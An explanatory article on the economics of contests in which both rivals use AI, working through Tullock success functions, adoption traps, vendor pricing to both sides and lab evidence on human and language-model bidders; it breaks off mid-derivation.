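# Who captures the surplus when both sides of a contest use AI

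## What does it mean for AI to be on both sides of a contest?

In economics, a contest is a rivalry in which people or organisations, called contestants, spend resources to win a prize or a larger share of one. For example, heirs hire lawyers to fight over an estate, firms lobby for the same government contract, and an insurer disputes a hospital's bill for a treatment. The prize is whatever the contestants compete for, measured in money. Effort is the work they put into getting it, whether done by people or software. *An Introduction to Contests*, a textbook chapter, gives examples ranging from elections and wars to sports leagues and patent races. These are all contests because the outcome depends on how much every party spends.

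In a contest, people fight over who will own goods, whereas standard economic theory studies people who trade goods they securely own (Corchón, *The theory of contests*). Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2007), in *Economics of Conflict*, make the same distinction by how inputs combine. A farmer's land, seed and labour work together to produce a crop, while two armies' guns work against each other, producing a win for one and a loss for the other.

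AI's value depends a good deal on whether it increases what there is to share or only helps people compete for it. If AI doubles what a farm can grow, there is more food to share, but if it doubles what both legal teams can write about an estate, the estate stays the same size. Some contests, such as a race to develop a drug, produce something of value, and Corchón distinguishes these from fights over things like a monopoly right. He writes that a planner who cared about social welfare would stop many of the fights over monopoly but might subsidise the research race.

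### From effort to shares

A contest success function is a formula that turns the contestants' efforts into shares of the prize. The economist Gordon Tullock introduced the most common family of these formulas in 1980, and its simplest member is:

share = own effort ÷ total effort

Suppose a hospital and an insurer dispute $100,000 of bills, and the hospital puts in 30 hours and the insurer 10. If they split the money in proportion to their hours, the hospital gets 30 ÷ (30 + 10) = 75%, or $75,000. If one side must win outright, 75% is the hospital's chance of winning.

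If both sides get software that makes every hour ten times as productive, and their hours stay fixed, the hospital's share is 300 ÷ 400, still 75%. If only the hospital had the software, its share would be 300 ÷ 310, about 97%. If only the insurer had it, the hospital's share would fall to 30 ÷ 130, about 23%. Each side gets a larger share by using the software whether or not the other does, even though the shares don't change when both use it.

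This result depends on the ratio formula. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, pointed out an awkward feature of that formula: a side that makes no effort loses everything, however little its opponent does. He proposed an alternative based on the difference between the two efforts, so that a party that refuses to fight still keeps something. Under his version, equal improvements are no longer neutral. With the setting he used in his numerical examples, a lead of 20 units gives the stronger side about 69% of the prize. If both efforts are multiplied by ten, the lead becomes 200 units and the stronger side gets more than 99.9%. Garfinkel and Skaperdas call the ratio form the workhorse of the field and attribute much of its popularity to mathematical convenience. It is a reasonable starting point, but it is not a measured law of how insurers and hospitals divide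 money.

### Three shapes of contest

The hospital and the insurer are dividing a fixed sum, so every dollar one gains on a disputed bill is a dollar the other loses. The formula above applies most directly to contests of this kind.

A contest works differently when many senders face one reviewer. Suppose 100 equally good applicants each send one application for a job, so each has a 1% chance. If AI lets each of them put in ten times the effort, their chances stay the same, but the employer has ten times as much to read. The employer is awarding the prize rather than competing for it, so it wants to pick the right person, and it now needs help with the reading. *Is AI Good for Democracy?* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) gives several such cases. Academic journals receive floods of AI-generated papers and turn to AI to review them. Brazil's courts began using AI to triage cases and then faced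 a growing number of cases filed with AI's help.

When an attacker faces a defender, the sum at stake need not be fixed, since a break-in to a company's network can cost the company far more than the thief makes from it. The two sides also do different work, so equal effort need not mean equal odds. Garfinkel and Skaperdas describe a way to allow for this by multiplying the defender's effort by a weight and the attacker's by one minus that weight. With a weight of 0.6 and equal efforts, the defender wins 60% of the time. AI might change the weight as well as the efforts, and the economist Tom Cunningham has sketched models of when it would favour each side.

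### Who buys the AI, and who sells it

American health insurance is an example of both sides buying AI. In January 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, launched a set of tools called Claude for Healthcare. Fortune's *Anthropic unveils Claude for Healthcare and expands life science features* (2026) listed hospitals, insurers and drug companies among the intended customers. One use is prior authorisation, the approval that an insurer requires before it will pay for certain treatments. Anthropic's announcement offered both insurers and hospitals a connection to the federal database of Medicare coverage rules, which could support an authorisation check or strengthen an appeal. According to TechTarget, the company also said that Claude could help hospitals and doctors write stronger appeals and help insurers process them faster. The same model can therefore draft a hospital's appeal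 and summarise it for the insurer.

A launch is evidence of what a company sells, but not of how often both sides of a dispute use the same model. General adoption is easier to establish. KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* cites a survey by the US association of state insurance regulators in which 84% of 93 insurers used AI or machine learning, and it describes hospitals and clinicians using AI too. The 84% is only a rough guide to AI use in disputes, because it covers any machine learning, including for unrelated tasks such as disease management.

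Vendors, the firms that sell AI to contestants, differ in what they stand to gain. Model developers such as Anthropic train general-purpose models and sell access to them. Product firms buy that access and build narrower tools with it, such as a program that only writes appeals. Fierce Healthcare's *Anthropic launches Claude for Healthcare to turbocharge AI efficiency* mentioned startups building products among those the new tools were meant to support. Some vendors are also contestants, such as an insurance group with a subsidiary that sells billing software to hospitals.

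A developer with customers in both camps has little reason to care who wins a given dispute, because it earns money from both the appeal and the reply. A product firm that serves only hospitals cares at least enough to show its customers that they are recovering more than they pay. The insurance group has a stake in the outcome as well as in the fee, so it could in principle profit by selling the other side a weaker tool.

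Vendors mainly charge either a usage price, which is set per unit of AI use and often per token (a fragment of text, roughly a short word), or an access fee, which is a fixed charge for access to the system. Most of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 came from tokens and a smaller part from subscriptions, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). With a usage price, every additional appeal or reply brings the vendor more revenue.

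### Where the prize goes

Contestants keep part of the prize as net gain after paying for their efforts, and vendors keep part as profit. The rest pays for the labour and computing that the contest used up.

In the earlier example of $100,000 of disputed bills, two equally matched sides would spend $25,000 each under the simple formula, as Cunningham works out. Without AI, all of that goes on staff. With AI, suppose each side spends $5,000 on staff and $20,000 on a vendor's product, and the vendor spends $16,000 in total to supply both sides. These figures are invented, but the arithmetic is the same for any others.

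| Where the $100,000 goes | Staff only | Staff and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Contestants' net gain | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Vendor's profit | $0 | $24,000 |
| Labour and computing used up | $50,000 | $26,000 |

With AI, the dispute uses $24,000 less in real resources, so the surplus, meaning the value left after real costs, has risen from $50,000 to $74,000. The hospital and the insurer have received none of the increase. They might receive most of it in another example, since much depends on what the vendor charges and whether the contestants keep spending as much as before.

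In economics, "dissipation" is the part of a prize that contestants use up by competing. Economists usually measure it, as in *Success functions in large contests* (2024), by comparing the contestants' total cost of effort with the prize. By that measure, dissipation is 50% in both columns of the table. The measure is accurate when contestants do the work themselves, because society loses everything they spend. When they buy the effort from a firm with a profit margin, however, part of what they spend becomes the firm's profit. Only the last row of the table is waste, so only that row counts as dissipation in the strict sense.

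The contest also affects people outside it. A patient waits for treatment while the hospital and the insurer argue, and the $100,000 doesn't include the harm from that delay. Schneier and Sanders describe both good and bad effects on the public. AI can help ordinary people write specific, well-informed comments on proposed rules that agencies find hard to dismiss, but agencies can also use AI to dismiss them anyway. Effects like these can outweigh everything in the table. Even if competitors in a research race spent as much as the prize was worth, the race would still be worthwhile if it produced a good enough medicine.

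### Why a vendor's revenue is not its profit

Schneier and Sanders write that whichever side leads in any of these races, "the house always wins", where the house is the large AI companies. These companies have enormous revenues, but revenue is the wrong measure of what they gain. In the table above, the vendor makes a profit of $24,000 on revenue of $40,000. A vendor with higher costs could have the same revenue and make no profit.

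Anthropic's accounts, which it published in late 2026 in preparation for selling shares to the public, show how wide the gap can be. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that in the second quarter of the year the company took in $11.6 billion and spent $5.6 billion on computing, or about 48 cents of each dollar before it paid its staff. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that third-quarter revenue rose to $17 billion and operating expenses to $17.5 billion, which left an operating loss of $567 million. The company mainly blamed the high price of computing bought at short notice, and also cited $2 billion in non-cash charges for matching its employees' charitable donations. Without those charges and the shares it gives to staff, its operating margin was 15%, so depending on the measure it either kept 15 cents of each dollar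 its customers paid or lost about 3.

Neither number can go directly into a table like the one above, because they cover all of Anthropic's customers, most of whom may not be in a contest. Part of the spending also pays for developing future models rather than answering today's requests, so the cost of handling one more appeal is probably well below the average.

Part of what a model developer pays for computing becomes profit for the firms that supply the chips and data centres. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue also flows through online marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*), and all three compete with it for users. Schneier and Sanders include chips and data centres in their idea of the house. This seems right, because stopping at the developer would mean counting a chipmaker's profit as waste.

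Price cuts on new models and contractual discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, but revenue still grew by more than $5 billion because usage rose so much. New customers, and work unrelated to any contest, may account for much of that growth.

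## Does total spending fall when AI makes effort cheaper for everyone?

In the simplest model of a contest, total spending does not fall. Contestants who can buy effort at a tenth of the old price buy ten times as much, so they spend the same amount. The hospital and insurer example relied on this result when it kept each side's spending at $25,000 after AI arrived. A few lines of algebra show why this happens and what would have to be different for AI to save the contestants money.

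### The two-sided contest

In Tullock's model, A and B compete for a prize worth V. A puts in x units of effort, B puts in y, and every unit costs c. A's share is x/(x + y), so A's net gain is:

V · x/(x + y) − c · x

A does best by adding effort until one more unit earns exactly what it costs. An extra unit raises A's share by about y/(x + y)², so A stops when:

V · y/(x + y)² = c

B solves the same problem with x and y swapped. Because the two sides are alike, they choose the same effort, and putting y = x into the condition gives V/(4x) = c. Each side's effort is therefore:

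x = V/(4c)

When each side puts in V/(4c) units of effort, neither can gain by changing only its own effort, which economists call an equilibrium. Each side spends c times V/(4c), so the unit cost c cancels out, leaving V/4 per side and V/2 in total.

Total spending stays the same because each unit of effort loses value as fast as it gets cheaper. If effort costs a tenth as much and both sides do ten times as much of it, one more unit changes each side's share of the prize by only a tenth as much, so a dollar of effort gains as much as before.

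The same thing happens with any success function that depends only on the ratio of efforts. If both sides pay the same price per unit of effort, the ratio of their efforts equals the ratio of their spending, so the contest can be described in dollars without the unit cost. Deng, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests*, measure effort by its cost in this way and give the equilibrium for a broad class of such functions. When the prize is worth the same to both sides, each spends a fraction of its value that depends only on the shape of the function, and for Tullock's simple formula that fraction is a quarter.

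### The adoption trap

Suppose the prize is worth 100, and a unit of effort costs 10 with staff alone and 1 with AI. Assume for now that the AI is free.

| Unit costs | Total effort | Each side spends | A nets | B nets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both 10 | 5 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| A 1, B 10 | 9.1 | 8.3 | 82.6 | 0.8 |
| Both 1 | 50 | 25 | 25 | 25 |

If only A adopts AI, A wins about 91% of the prize and its payoff rises from 25 to 82.6, while B's falls from 25 to 0.8. B can get back to 25 by adopting too. Each side therefore gains by adopting, whether or not the other does. Once both have adopted, each has the same payoff as at the start but produces ten times as much effort.

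If the software is free, the contestants are no worse off than before. But if adopting it costs each side 10, both still adopt, and each ends up with 15 instead of 25. Each would pay up to about 24 to avoid being the only one without AI, so a vendor can charge a lot.

*Hope, Signals, and Silicon* (2025) applies this logic to young researchers competing for places on doctoral programmes. In its model, a professor who uses AI to raise an assistant's visible output makes every other assistant look worse, so all the professors use it and the assistants as a group gain nothing. The paper explains how such an arms race could arise from assumptions about how professors behave, but it does not measure one.

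### When the two sides have different costs

If A pays c₁ per unit and B pays c₂, the two stopping conditions are V · y/(x + y)² = c₁ and V · x/(x + y)² = c₂. Dividing one by the other gives c₁x = c₂y, so the two sides spend the same amount of money even though one gets more effort for it. Each spends:

V · c₁c₂/(c₁ + c₂)²

If AI makes effort ten times cheaper for both the strong and the weak side, neither side's share nor its spending will change, because only the ratio of their costs matters.

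Total spending is highest when both sides have equal costs. Suppose A's effort costs 10 and B's costs 40, perhaps because A has experienced lawyers and B does not. Each spends 16, A nets 64 and B nets 4. If AI then brings both costs down to 1, each spends 25 and nets 25, which leaves B much better off and A much worse off. Effort has become cheaper for both, but total spending has risen from 32 to 50 because B can now compete on equal terms. We should expect this result if AI helps unskilled contestants most, and whether it is good depends on whether B deserved to win more often.

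Total spending does fall while only one side has AI. In the table it drops from 50 to about 17, since B has little reason to fight and A has little need to. Economists call this the discouragement effect. It also occurs within long disputes. Deng and colleagues show that in a contest with several battles, such as a patent case with repeated appeals, an early loss can discourage the loser so much that the parties' total spending stays below the value of the prize. A fall in spending soon after one side adopts AI may therefore last only until the other side catches up.

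The discouragement comes partly from the formula. Sorokin and Matros (2026), in *Suppression and Empowerment in Contests*, point out that in Tullock contests extra effort by the leader always makes the trailing side's effort less effective. They build an alternative in which it can make that effort more effective, as in a research race with weak patents, where the leader's discoveries leak out and help the follower.

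### Cheaper entry

With n equal contestants, each stops at the point where V · (n − 1)/(nX) = c, where X is everyone's effort added together. Total spending, c times X, is then:

V · (n − 1)/n

Two contestants spend half the prize between them, five spend 80% of it and ten spend 90%. Each one's net gain is V/n², so with a prize of 100 it falls from 25 to 4 to 1. Again, neither total spending nor net gain depends on the unit cost of effort. Both depend on the number of contestants, which AI can increase by making it easier to take part.

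Whether this raises total waste depends on what was keeping people out. Suppose entering costs a fixed 4, for example to prepare the basic paperwork. People enter until the last one just breaks even, which happens with five contestants, who spend 80 on effort and 20 on entry. If AI cuts the entry cost to 1, ten people enter and spend 90 on effort and 10 on entry. Total costs equal the whole prize of 100 in both cases. But if entry had been free, and others had stayed out only because they did not know how to write an application, then AI that supplies the skill and increases the number of contestants from five to ten raises total costs from 80 to 90.

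New entrants raise total spending most when a contest is small. Valvassori Bolgè (2026) notes in *Optimal Large-Contest Design* that applications for the European Research Council's latest Starting Grants rose 60.4% in a year. AI may account for part of that rise, but we can't tell how much from the count alone. With this many applicants, (n − 1)/n is already close to 1, so the formula leaves almost no room for their total spending to rise. Each applicant should spend less as more enter, and the extra burden falls mainly on reviewers.

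These formulas assume that contestants choose their effort without seeing what others have chosen. *Optimal sequential contests* (Hinnosaar, 2018) shows that total effort is higher when contestants move in turn and can see earlier efforts, because early movers work harder to discourage those who come later. Five contestants moving in turn put in more total effort than 24 moving at once. With two equal contestants, the order makes no difference. So in a contest with several parties, AI that lets each one watch its rivals more closely could raise spending even if it did not make effort cheaper.

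### How decisive effort is

Tullock's general formula raises each side's effort to a power r before comparing them, so A's share is xʳ/(xʳ + yʳ). The higher r is, the more decisive effort becomes. When r is small, luck or the merits of the case mostly decide the outcome, and when r is large, a slight lead in effort nearly settles it. Two equal contestants together spend rV/2, which is 25 at r = 0.5, 50 at r = 1 and 100 at r = 2 for a prize of 100. The rV/2 formula fails when r is above 2, because both sides would lose money and would rather spend nothing. AI could change r without changing the price of effort. For example, if an AI reviewer picked up small differences in polish that a tired human would have missed, polish would become more decisive and applicants would spend more on it.

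There is another route to the same result. *How Wasteful is Signaling?* (2026) shows that a low exponent is mathematically equivalent to effort that gets steadily more expensive as a contestant does more of it. Human work is often like this, because the tenth hour of a day costs more in overtime and mistakes than the first. Two contestants spend a quarter of the prize in total if cost rises with the square of effort, and half if every unit of effort costs the same. AI does not get tired, so replacing staff with AI may move total spending from a quarter of the prize towards half, even if AI is cheaper than staff at every level of effort.

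In the extreme case, the side with more effort always wins, and both sides still pay for their effort. This is an all-pay auction, the limit of Tullock's formula as r grows without bound. No fixed amount of spending can be an equilibrium, because the rival would spend slightly more. Instead, each side picks its spending at random, with every amount between 0 and V equally likely. Spending s then wins with probability s/V and brings in s on average, so each side breaks even. On average, the two sides together spend the whole prize. A fall in unit cost shared by both sides also leaves spending unchanged here.

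In an all-pay auction, however, a side that lags in AI gains nothing by catching up. Suppose the prize is 100 and each unit of effort costs 1 for the side with AI and 10 for the other. The side with AI nets 90 and the other nets nothing. If the other side also adopts AI, both net nothing, so it will not adopt if the software costs anything. In very decisive contests, one side may therefore keep its lead in AI without any response from the other.

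The model in *Search Contests* (2026) is closer to how people use text generators. Each contestant makes drafts one at a time, paying for each, and submits the best. With two players, a prize of 100 and a cost of 10 per draft, each makes five drafts on average, stopping once it has one from the top 20% of what it could produce. At a cost of 1 per draft, each makes 50 on average and holds out for the top 2%. Total spending is 100 in both cases. The winning submission is better when drafts cost less, so the extra drafts are not pure waste if somebody has a use for a better submission.

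### When cheaper effort does change spending

If effort is capped, total spending can fall when effort gets cheaper. In the example with a prize of 100, suppose a page limit caps each side at 5 units of effort. At a cost of 10 per unit, the limit has no effect because each side wants only 2.5 units. At a cost of 1 per unit, each side wants far more than 5 units but is held to 5, so each spends 5 and nets 45 instead of 25.

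But AI can also raise total spending by removing a limit on effort. Suppose each side has only enough trained staff for 1 unit of effort, at a cost of 10. Each spends 10 and nets 40. If AI then supplies unlimited effort at 1 per unit, each spends 25 and nets 25. A hospital's billing office and an insurer's claims department could be in this position if both were short of staff, and cheaper effort would then leave both worse off.

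Spending also falls if extra effort soon adds little to the chance of winning. Kirkegaard (2024), in *Financial Constraints and Multivariate Incomplete Information in the Mixture Model of Contests*, studies contests in which effort raises the chance of a good performance but can never guarantee a win. As an invented example, suppose that a good performance beats a poor one 90% of the time, and that x units of effort produce a good performance with probability 1 − e⁻ˣ, which climbs quickly and then levels off. With a prize of 100, cutting the unit cost of effort from 10 to 1 raises each side's effort from 1.4 units to 3.7 but lowers its spending from 13.9 to 3.7. Each side's expected net gain rises from 36 to 46.

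In this version, both sides are better off when both adopt AI than they were before it existed, so there is no trap. A side that adopts alone nets 55 and leaves its rival with 27. It therefore matters a great deal whether a contest saturates. An appeal that already cites every relevant rule may gain little from another draft, which suggests saturation. But a sender who can file another appeal, or apply somewhere else, can spend the extra effort there.

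Total spending can rise when success depends on the gap between efforts instead of the ratio. In Hirshleifer's numerical example, with a prize of 100, the first unit of effort against an idle opponent brings in exactly 1. If a unit of effort costs 1 or more, neither side fights and each keeps 50. If AI pushes the cost below 1, the peaceful split ends and a contest begins. Peace is impossible under Tullock's formula, because an idle side loses everything to an opponent who makes any effort, so somebody always fights. People leave many real disputes alone because they are not worth the trouble, as when a patient pays a small charge without arguing. AI may affect total spending most by making these disputes worth fighting over.

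### What people do in laboratory contests

Economists have tested Tullock's model with volunteers playing for real money. In the earliest experiment, by Millner and Pratt in 1989, pairs of people competed for $8, and each could buy a better chance of winning it. The model predicts that each will spend $2, but they spent significantly more. Sheremeta (2013), in *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments*, reviewed 30 such studies and found significant overspending in 28 of them. Median spending was 72% above the prediction, and overspending in the 28 studies ranged from 10% to 256%.

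Overspending gets worse as the group grows. Sheremeta reports an experiment by Lim and colleagues in which it was 30% with two players, 61% with four and 230% with nine. Applying those rates to the model's predictions gives these totals:

| Players | Predicted spending, % of prize | Actual spending, % of prize |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 65 |
| 4 | 75 | 121 |
| 9 | 89 | 293 |

The nine players together spent nearly three times the value of the prize. If people outside the laboratory behave even roughly like this, the model understates the risk from cheaper entry.

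Mistakes explain part of the overspending. In one of Sheremeta's experiments, four players competed for a prize of 120, and the model predicts that each will spend 22.5. Players who had 60 to spend put in 29.3 on average, and players who had 40 put in 21.0, as would be expected if some people chose more or less at random from the amounts available. Some people also enjoy winning for its own sake. When Sheremeta offered a prize of zero, more than 40% of players still spent something to win it. Overspending is smaller when players divide the prize in proportion to their efforts than when one player wins it all, so a hospital and an insurer splitting a bill may overspend less than applicants for a single job.

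More recently, Kovenock, Song and Trevisan (2026), in *Identity-dependent externalities can mitigate overbidding in Tullock contests*, also found robust overspending in their standard contests, but not when players' payoffs also depended on which rival won.

These experiments measure how much people overspend, but they don't directly test what happens when effort gets cheaper for everyone. The dollar argument still applies to people who overspend, as long as they think in dollars. Someone who habitually spends $3 instead of the predicted $2 faces the same choice in dollars after the price of effort falls, and should keep spending $3. People who think in hours, or who enjoy the work of competing, could respond differently.

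### Contests with AI agents

If AI makes fewer mistakes than people and gets no thrill from winning, letting it decide how much to spend could save money that cheaper effort would not. In the two-player laboratory contest above, eliminating overspending would cut the total from 65% of the prize to 50%.

Evidence from ordinary auctions, where only the winner pays, points this way. Shah, Zhu and Jiang (2025) report in *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* that people bid too much in second-price auctions, in which the winner pays the runner-up's bid. Most of the language models that didn't bid as theory recommends bid too little. When each bidder knew what the item was worth to it, a model that reasoned at length before answering bid almost exactly the recommended amount.

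There is less evidence on contests in which losers pay as well as winners. Teo (2026), in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, looked for studies comparing language models with people in Tullock contests or all-pay auctions and found none published by May 2026. Colonel Blotto is a similar game, in which each side divides a fixed budget among several battlefields. In *Not Yet* (2026), more than 200 people beat a set of popular language models at it. Because the budget is fixed, this result shows how well the models divide it but not how much they would choose to spend.

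The most relevant experiment, Ferraz and Houf's *Opposite effects of human and optimising-machine labels on escalation in a live auction* (2026), put people against purpose-built AI agents. It recruited 1,395 people for 30 rounds of a live all-pay auction with a prize of 100 points. Bids rose in steps of 5, and the loser paid too. Someone who had bid 95 against a rival's 100 would lose 95 by stopping, but only 5 by bidding 105 and winning, so it made sense to keep bidding past the value of the prize. The winning bid averaged 50 in the median pair, but more than 100 in 14% of pairs.

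Some participants faced another person, and others faced an agent trained on about 104,000 moves by earlier human players. Facing an agent lowered the median winning bid by about 9 points. But both players finished with a profit in only 5.1% of the pairs that included an agent, compared with 14.9% of human pairs. Two people sometimes settled into an unspoken truce, taking turns to win with low bids, and the agents seldom did. Ferraz and Houf attribute this to the training data, in which only 28 of the 206 human pairs had managed such a truce, too few for the agents to learn it.

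Whether today's language models would reach a truce seems to depend on which model a contestant uses. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, ran 25 models through 38 standard games from game theory. The models behaved much alike in the competitive games but very differently in the prisoner's dilemma. In that game, each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if they cooperate than if they both betray. GPT-5 Nano cooperated 1.5% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 71.5%. Newer models have since replaced many of these, and the study found that a developer's next model can behave quite differently from its last. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), agents also tended to cooperate rather than play the equilibrium when their instructions described several rounds and a game in which both could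 gain.

If a hospital and an insurer both had their agents hold back, they could spend much less than half the prize. But either would profit greatly by telling its agent to press harder while the other's held back.

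## How much can a vendor that supplies both sides charge?

In the adoption trap, when the prize is 100, a contestant would pay up to about 24 to avoid being the only one without AI, even though neither side wins more once both have it. The vendor's price therefore depends more on what happens to a customer who refuses AI than on what AI does for a customer. Economists have studied this kind of pricing in patent licensing and in sales to competing firms, and a few have applied the analysis to the arms trade.

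### Arming both sides

*War profiteering* (Vesperoni, 2014) models a dealer who cares only about money and can sell weapons to both sides of a conflict. The dealer makes each side a take-it-or-leave-it offer of a fixed quantity of weapons for a fixed payment. More weapons give a side a larger share of the contested resources and leave its rival with less.

The same analysis can apply to AI instead of weapons. Suppose the prize is 100, each side's share equals its strength divided by the two sides' total strength, and AI raises a side's strength from 1 to 4. Without AI, the sides split the prize 50–50. If only one side has AI, it gets 4 ÷ (4 + 1) = 80% and the other gets 20%. If both have it, they split 50–50 again.

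A side that refuses the vendor's offer while its rival accepts gets 20, its outside option. Accepting brings it back to 50, so it will pay up to 30. The vendor charges each side 30 and collects 60. Each side still wins 50 but keeps only 20 after paying the vendor.

Both sides would be better off if both refused, but as in the adoption trap, each gains by accepting, whether or not its rival does. At a price of 29, a side that accepts nets 21 instead of 20 if its rival also accepts, and 51 instead of 50 if its rival refuses. An agreement to refuse would need somebody to enforce it.

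The price rises with the strength of the AI:

| Strength with AI (1 without) | Each side pays | Each side nets | Vendor collects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16.7 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 4 | 30.0 | 20.0 | 60.0 |
| 10 | 40.9 | 9.1 | 81.8 |
| 100 | 49.0 | 1.0 | 98.0 |

The contestants end up poorer as the product gets better, because it becomes more dangerous to be without it.

Vesperoni's main theorem covers every success function in which the two shares always add up to the whole prize. In that case the dealer sells to both sides if the weapons are cheap enough to supply, and to neither if they are not. It never pays to arm only one. To see why, write s(a, b) for the share of a side that has a weapons when its rival has b. If the dealer sells q weapons to one side only, that side will pay for the improvement on an even split:

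s(q, 0) − 1/2

If the dealer sells q to both, each will pay for the difference between an even split and being the only side without weapons:

1/2 − s(0, q)

Because the shares add up to one, s(0, q) equals 1 − s(q, 0), and the two expressions are equal. In the example, a side pays 30 to get ahead (from 50 to 80) or 30 to avoid falling behind (from 20 to 50). The second customer therefore brings in as much as the first, and a dealer who can profit from one sale doubles that profit by selling to both sides. Vesperoni proves that even when the packages are unequal, the two sides together pay the sum of what each would have paid alone.

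Since the prize stays the same size, the three parties together lose only what it costs to supply the AI. If it cost the vendor 2 to run each side's AI, then 4 of the 60 it collected would be lost and 56 would be profit.

### When it pays to arm one side

The result changes when a third party also has a claim on the prize. Suppose two newcomers challenge an incumbent who keeps the whole prize unless a newcomer has AI, and the newcomer with more AI always wins. If the vendor sold to only one newcomer, that newcomer would pay 100 for the smallest usable amount. If it sold to both, each would pay 50, so the vendor would collect the same 100 but have to supply twice as much.

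If the incumbent is harder to beat, the number of customers the vendor should supply depends on whether AI has increasing or diminishing returns. Suppose the incumbent has a strength of 1 and the newcomers have none without AI. Newcomers who don't buy get nothing, so the vendor can charge buyers everything they win. Suppose also that it supplies four units in total. If strength rises with the square of the units, one customer with all four wins 94% of the prize, while two customers with two each win 89% together. If strength rises with the square root instead, one customer wins 67% and two win 74%. Vesperoni shows that the dealer arms one side when returns are increasing and both when they are diminishing.

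A vendor also prefers a single customer when two armed rivals would mostly hurt each other. In one of Vesperoni's formulas, two rivals and a neutral bystander split a prize of 100 equally if nobody has weapons. If one rival's strength rises from 1 to 10, it gets 47.6 and the other rival gets 4.8. If both rise to 10, each gets 8.3 and the bystander gets the rest. The vendor can charge a lone customer up to 14.3, the amount that customer gains by buying. It can charge two customers only 3.6 each, because either one would still get 4.8 without buying.

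The theorem fits a hospital and an insurer dividing a bill well, because whatever one doesn't get, the other does. Two applicants in a pool of hundreds are more like the newcomers, since most of what either gains comes from the rest of the pool.

As evidence, Vesperoni lists sellers who supplied both sides of a conflict. Gunsmiths in Liège sold to both the Dutch rebels and their Spanish rulers, and in the late 1880s the Swedish firm Nordenfelt sold early submarines to both Greece and the Ottoman Empire. Vesperoni argues that these sellers were after profit, because a seller with a political motive would arm only the side it favoured. But the list also includes the United States, which had a political reason to sell comparable amounts of weapons to Saudi Arabia, Egypt and Israel: keeping a balance of power. The cases show that two-sided selling can be found in most centuries, but they are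 little help in judging how often a dealer chose just one side, or whether prices were close to the model's predictions.

Some vendors are themselves contestants, such as the insurance group whose subsidiary sells billing software to hospitals. In *Trading Arms With the Enemy*, Malizard and Pietri (2017) ask why a country would sell weapons to its enemy, as Britain and Germany traded military materials before the First World War. In their model, the buyer makes fewer weapons of its own when it can import better ones. If both countries are rich enough, the trade saves resources without changing the total number of weapons in use or the balance of power. The seller always takes the larger part of the saving. The deal holds only if the seller makes better weapons than the buyer and is also more productive in civilian work. By the same reasoning, an insurance group could profit from selling hospitals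 good software, provided the hospitals would otherwise have found another way to fight its claims department.

### Charging for not selling

A vendor may be able to charge without delivering anything. *How (Not) to Sell Nuclear Weapons* (Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti, 1996) begins with the 176 intercontinental missiles that Ukraine inherited from the Soviet Union. The United States and Russia had no use for the missiles but feared that another country would buy them. In 1994 the United States gave Ukraine $350 million in economic aid, $350 million towards dismantling the weapons and another $200 million, and Russia is thought to have cancelled about $900 million of debt.

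In their model, a seller has one item, and each buyer loses something if a rival gets it. The seller announces its rules, and each buyer decides whether to take part. A buyer who stays out pays nothing, but still suffers if the item goes to a rival. The seller's best threat to each buyer is to sell to the rival that buyer fears most if the buyer stays out. This threat lets the seller collect money even from buyers who don't get the item. If the harm to the losers is much larger than the value to the winner, the seller earns most by collecting payments and selling to nobody.

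Applied to the example in which AI raises strength from 1 to 4, this gives the vendor three ways to earn the same 60:

| Vendor's plan | A pays | B pays | Split | Each nets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sell to both | 30 | 30 | 50–50 | 20 |
| Sell only to A, or to B if A refuses | 60 | 0 | 80–20 | 20 |
| Sell to neither, for a payment from each | 30 | 30 | 50–50 | 20 |

Selling to neither side costs the vendor the least and wastes nothing, but it looks a lot like extortion and works only if both customers believe the vendor would carry out its threat.

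Exclusive deals have a similar problem. After A has paid 60 to be the only customer, the vendor would be tempted to sell to B too, because B would pay another 30 to get back from 20 to 50. If A expects this, it won't pay 60. Jehiel and colleagues say this fear of later deals with rivals recurs in research on suppliers, and they avoid the problem by assuming that the seller can commit to its rules. A contract can help, but a developer that sells a general-purpose model to anyone with a credit card would find it hard to promise that one side of a dispute will never use it.

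### When customers choose how much to use

In Vesperoni's model each side buys a fixed package. Most AI customers instead pay for what they use, so the vendor's price also affects how hard they compete. The next example allows for this, using invented numbers.

The prize is 100. A unit of effort costs a contestant 10 if its staff do it. AI can do the same unit with computing that costs the vendor 1. Each side decides whether to sign up for AI, sees what the other decided, and then chooses its effort. Under the ratio formula, a side that pays c per unit against a rival that pays d nets:

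100 · (d/(c + d))²

If both sides pay the same price, each spends 25 and nets 25, as before. At a price of p per unit they buy 50/p units between them. The results depend on who sells the AI and how:

| Who supplies the effort | Each contestant nets | Vendor's profit | Resources used up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff only | 25 | 0 | 50 (labour) |
| Competing vendors, price 1 | 25 | 0 | 50 (computing) |
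| One vendor, price just under 10 | 25 | 45 | 5 (computing) |
| One vendor, price about 3 plus a fee of about 19.7 | 5.3 | 72.7 | 16.7 (computing) |

When vendors compete, they push the price per unit down to 1, the cost of computing. The contestants then buy 50 units instead of the 5 they would get from staff, and all 50 that they spend goes on computing.

A single vendor that can set only a usage price earns p − 1 on each of the 50/p units it sells, for a total profit of 50 − 50/p. Profit rises with the price, so the vendor charges just under 10, the price at which customers would go back to using staff. The contestants again spend 25 each and buy 5 units in total. Those units cost the vendor 5, so it keeps 45.

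If the vendor can also charge an access fee, the threat of being left behind becomes valuable. A side that refuses has to fight with staff at 10 per unit against a rival paying p, and nets 100 · (p/(10 + p))². The fee can be as large as the gap between that and 25. The vendor's profit from both sides is then:

100 − 200 · (p/(10 + p))² − 50/p

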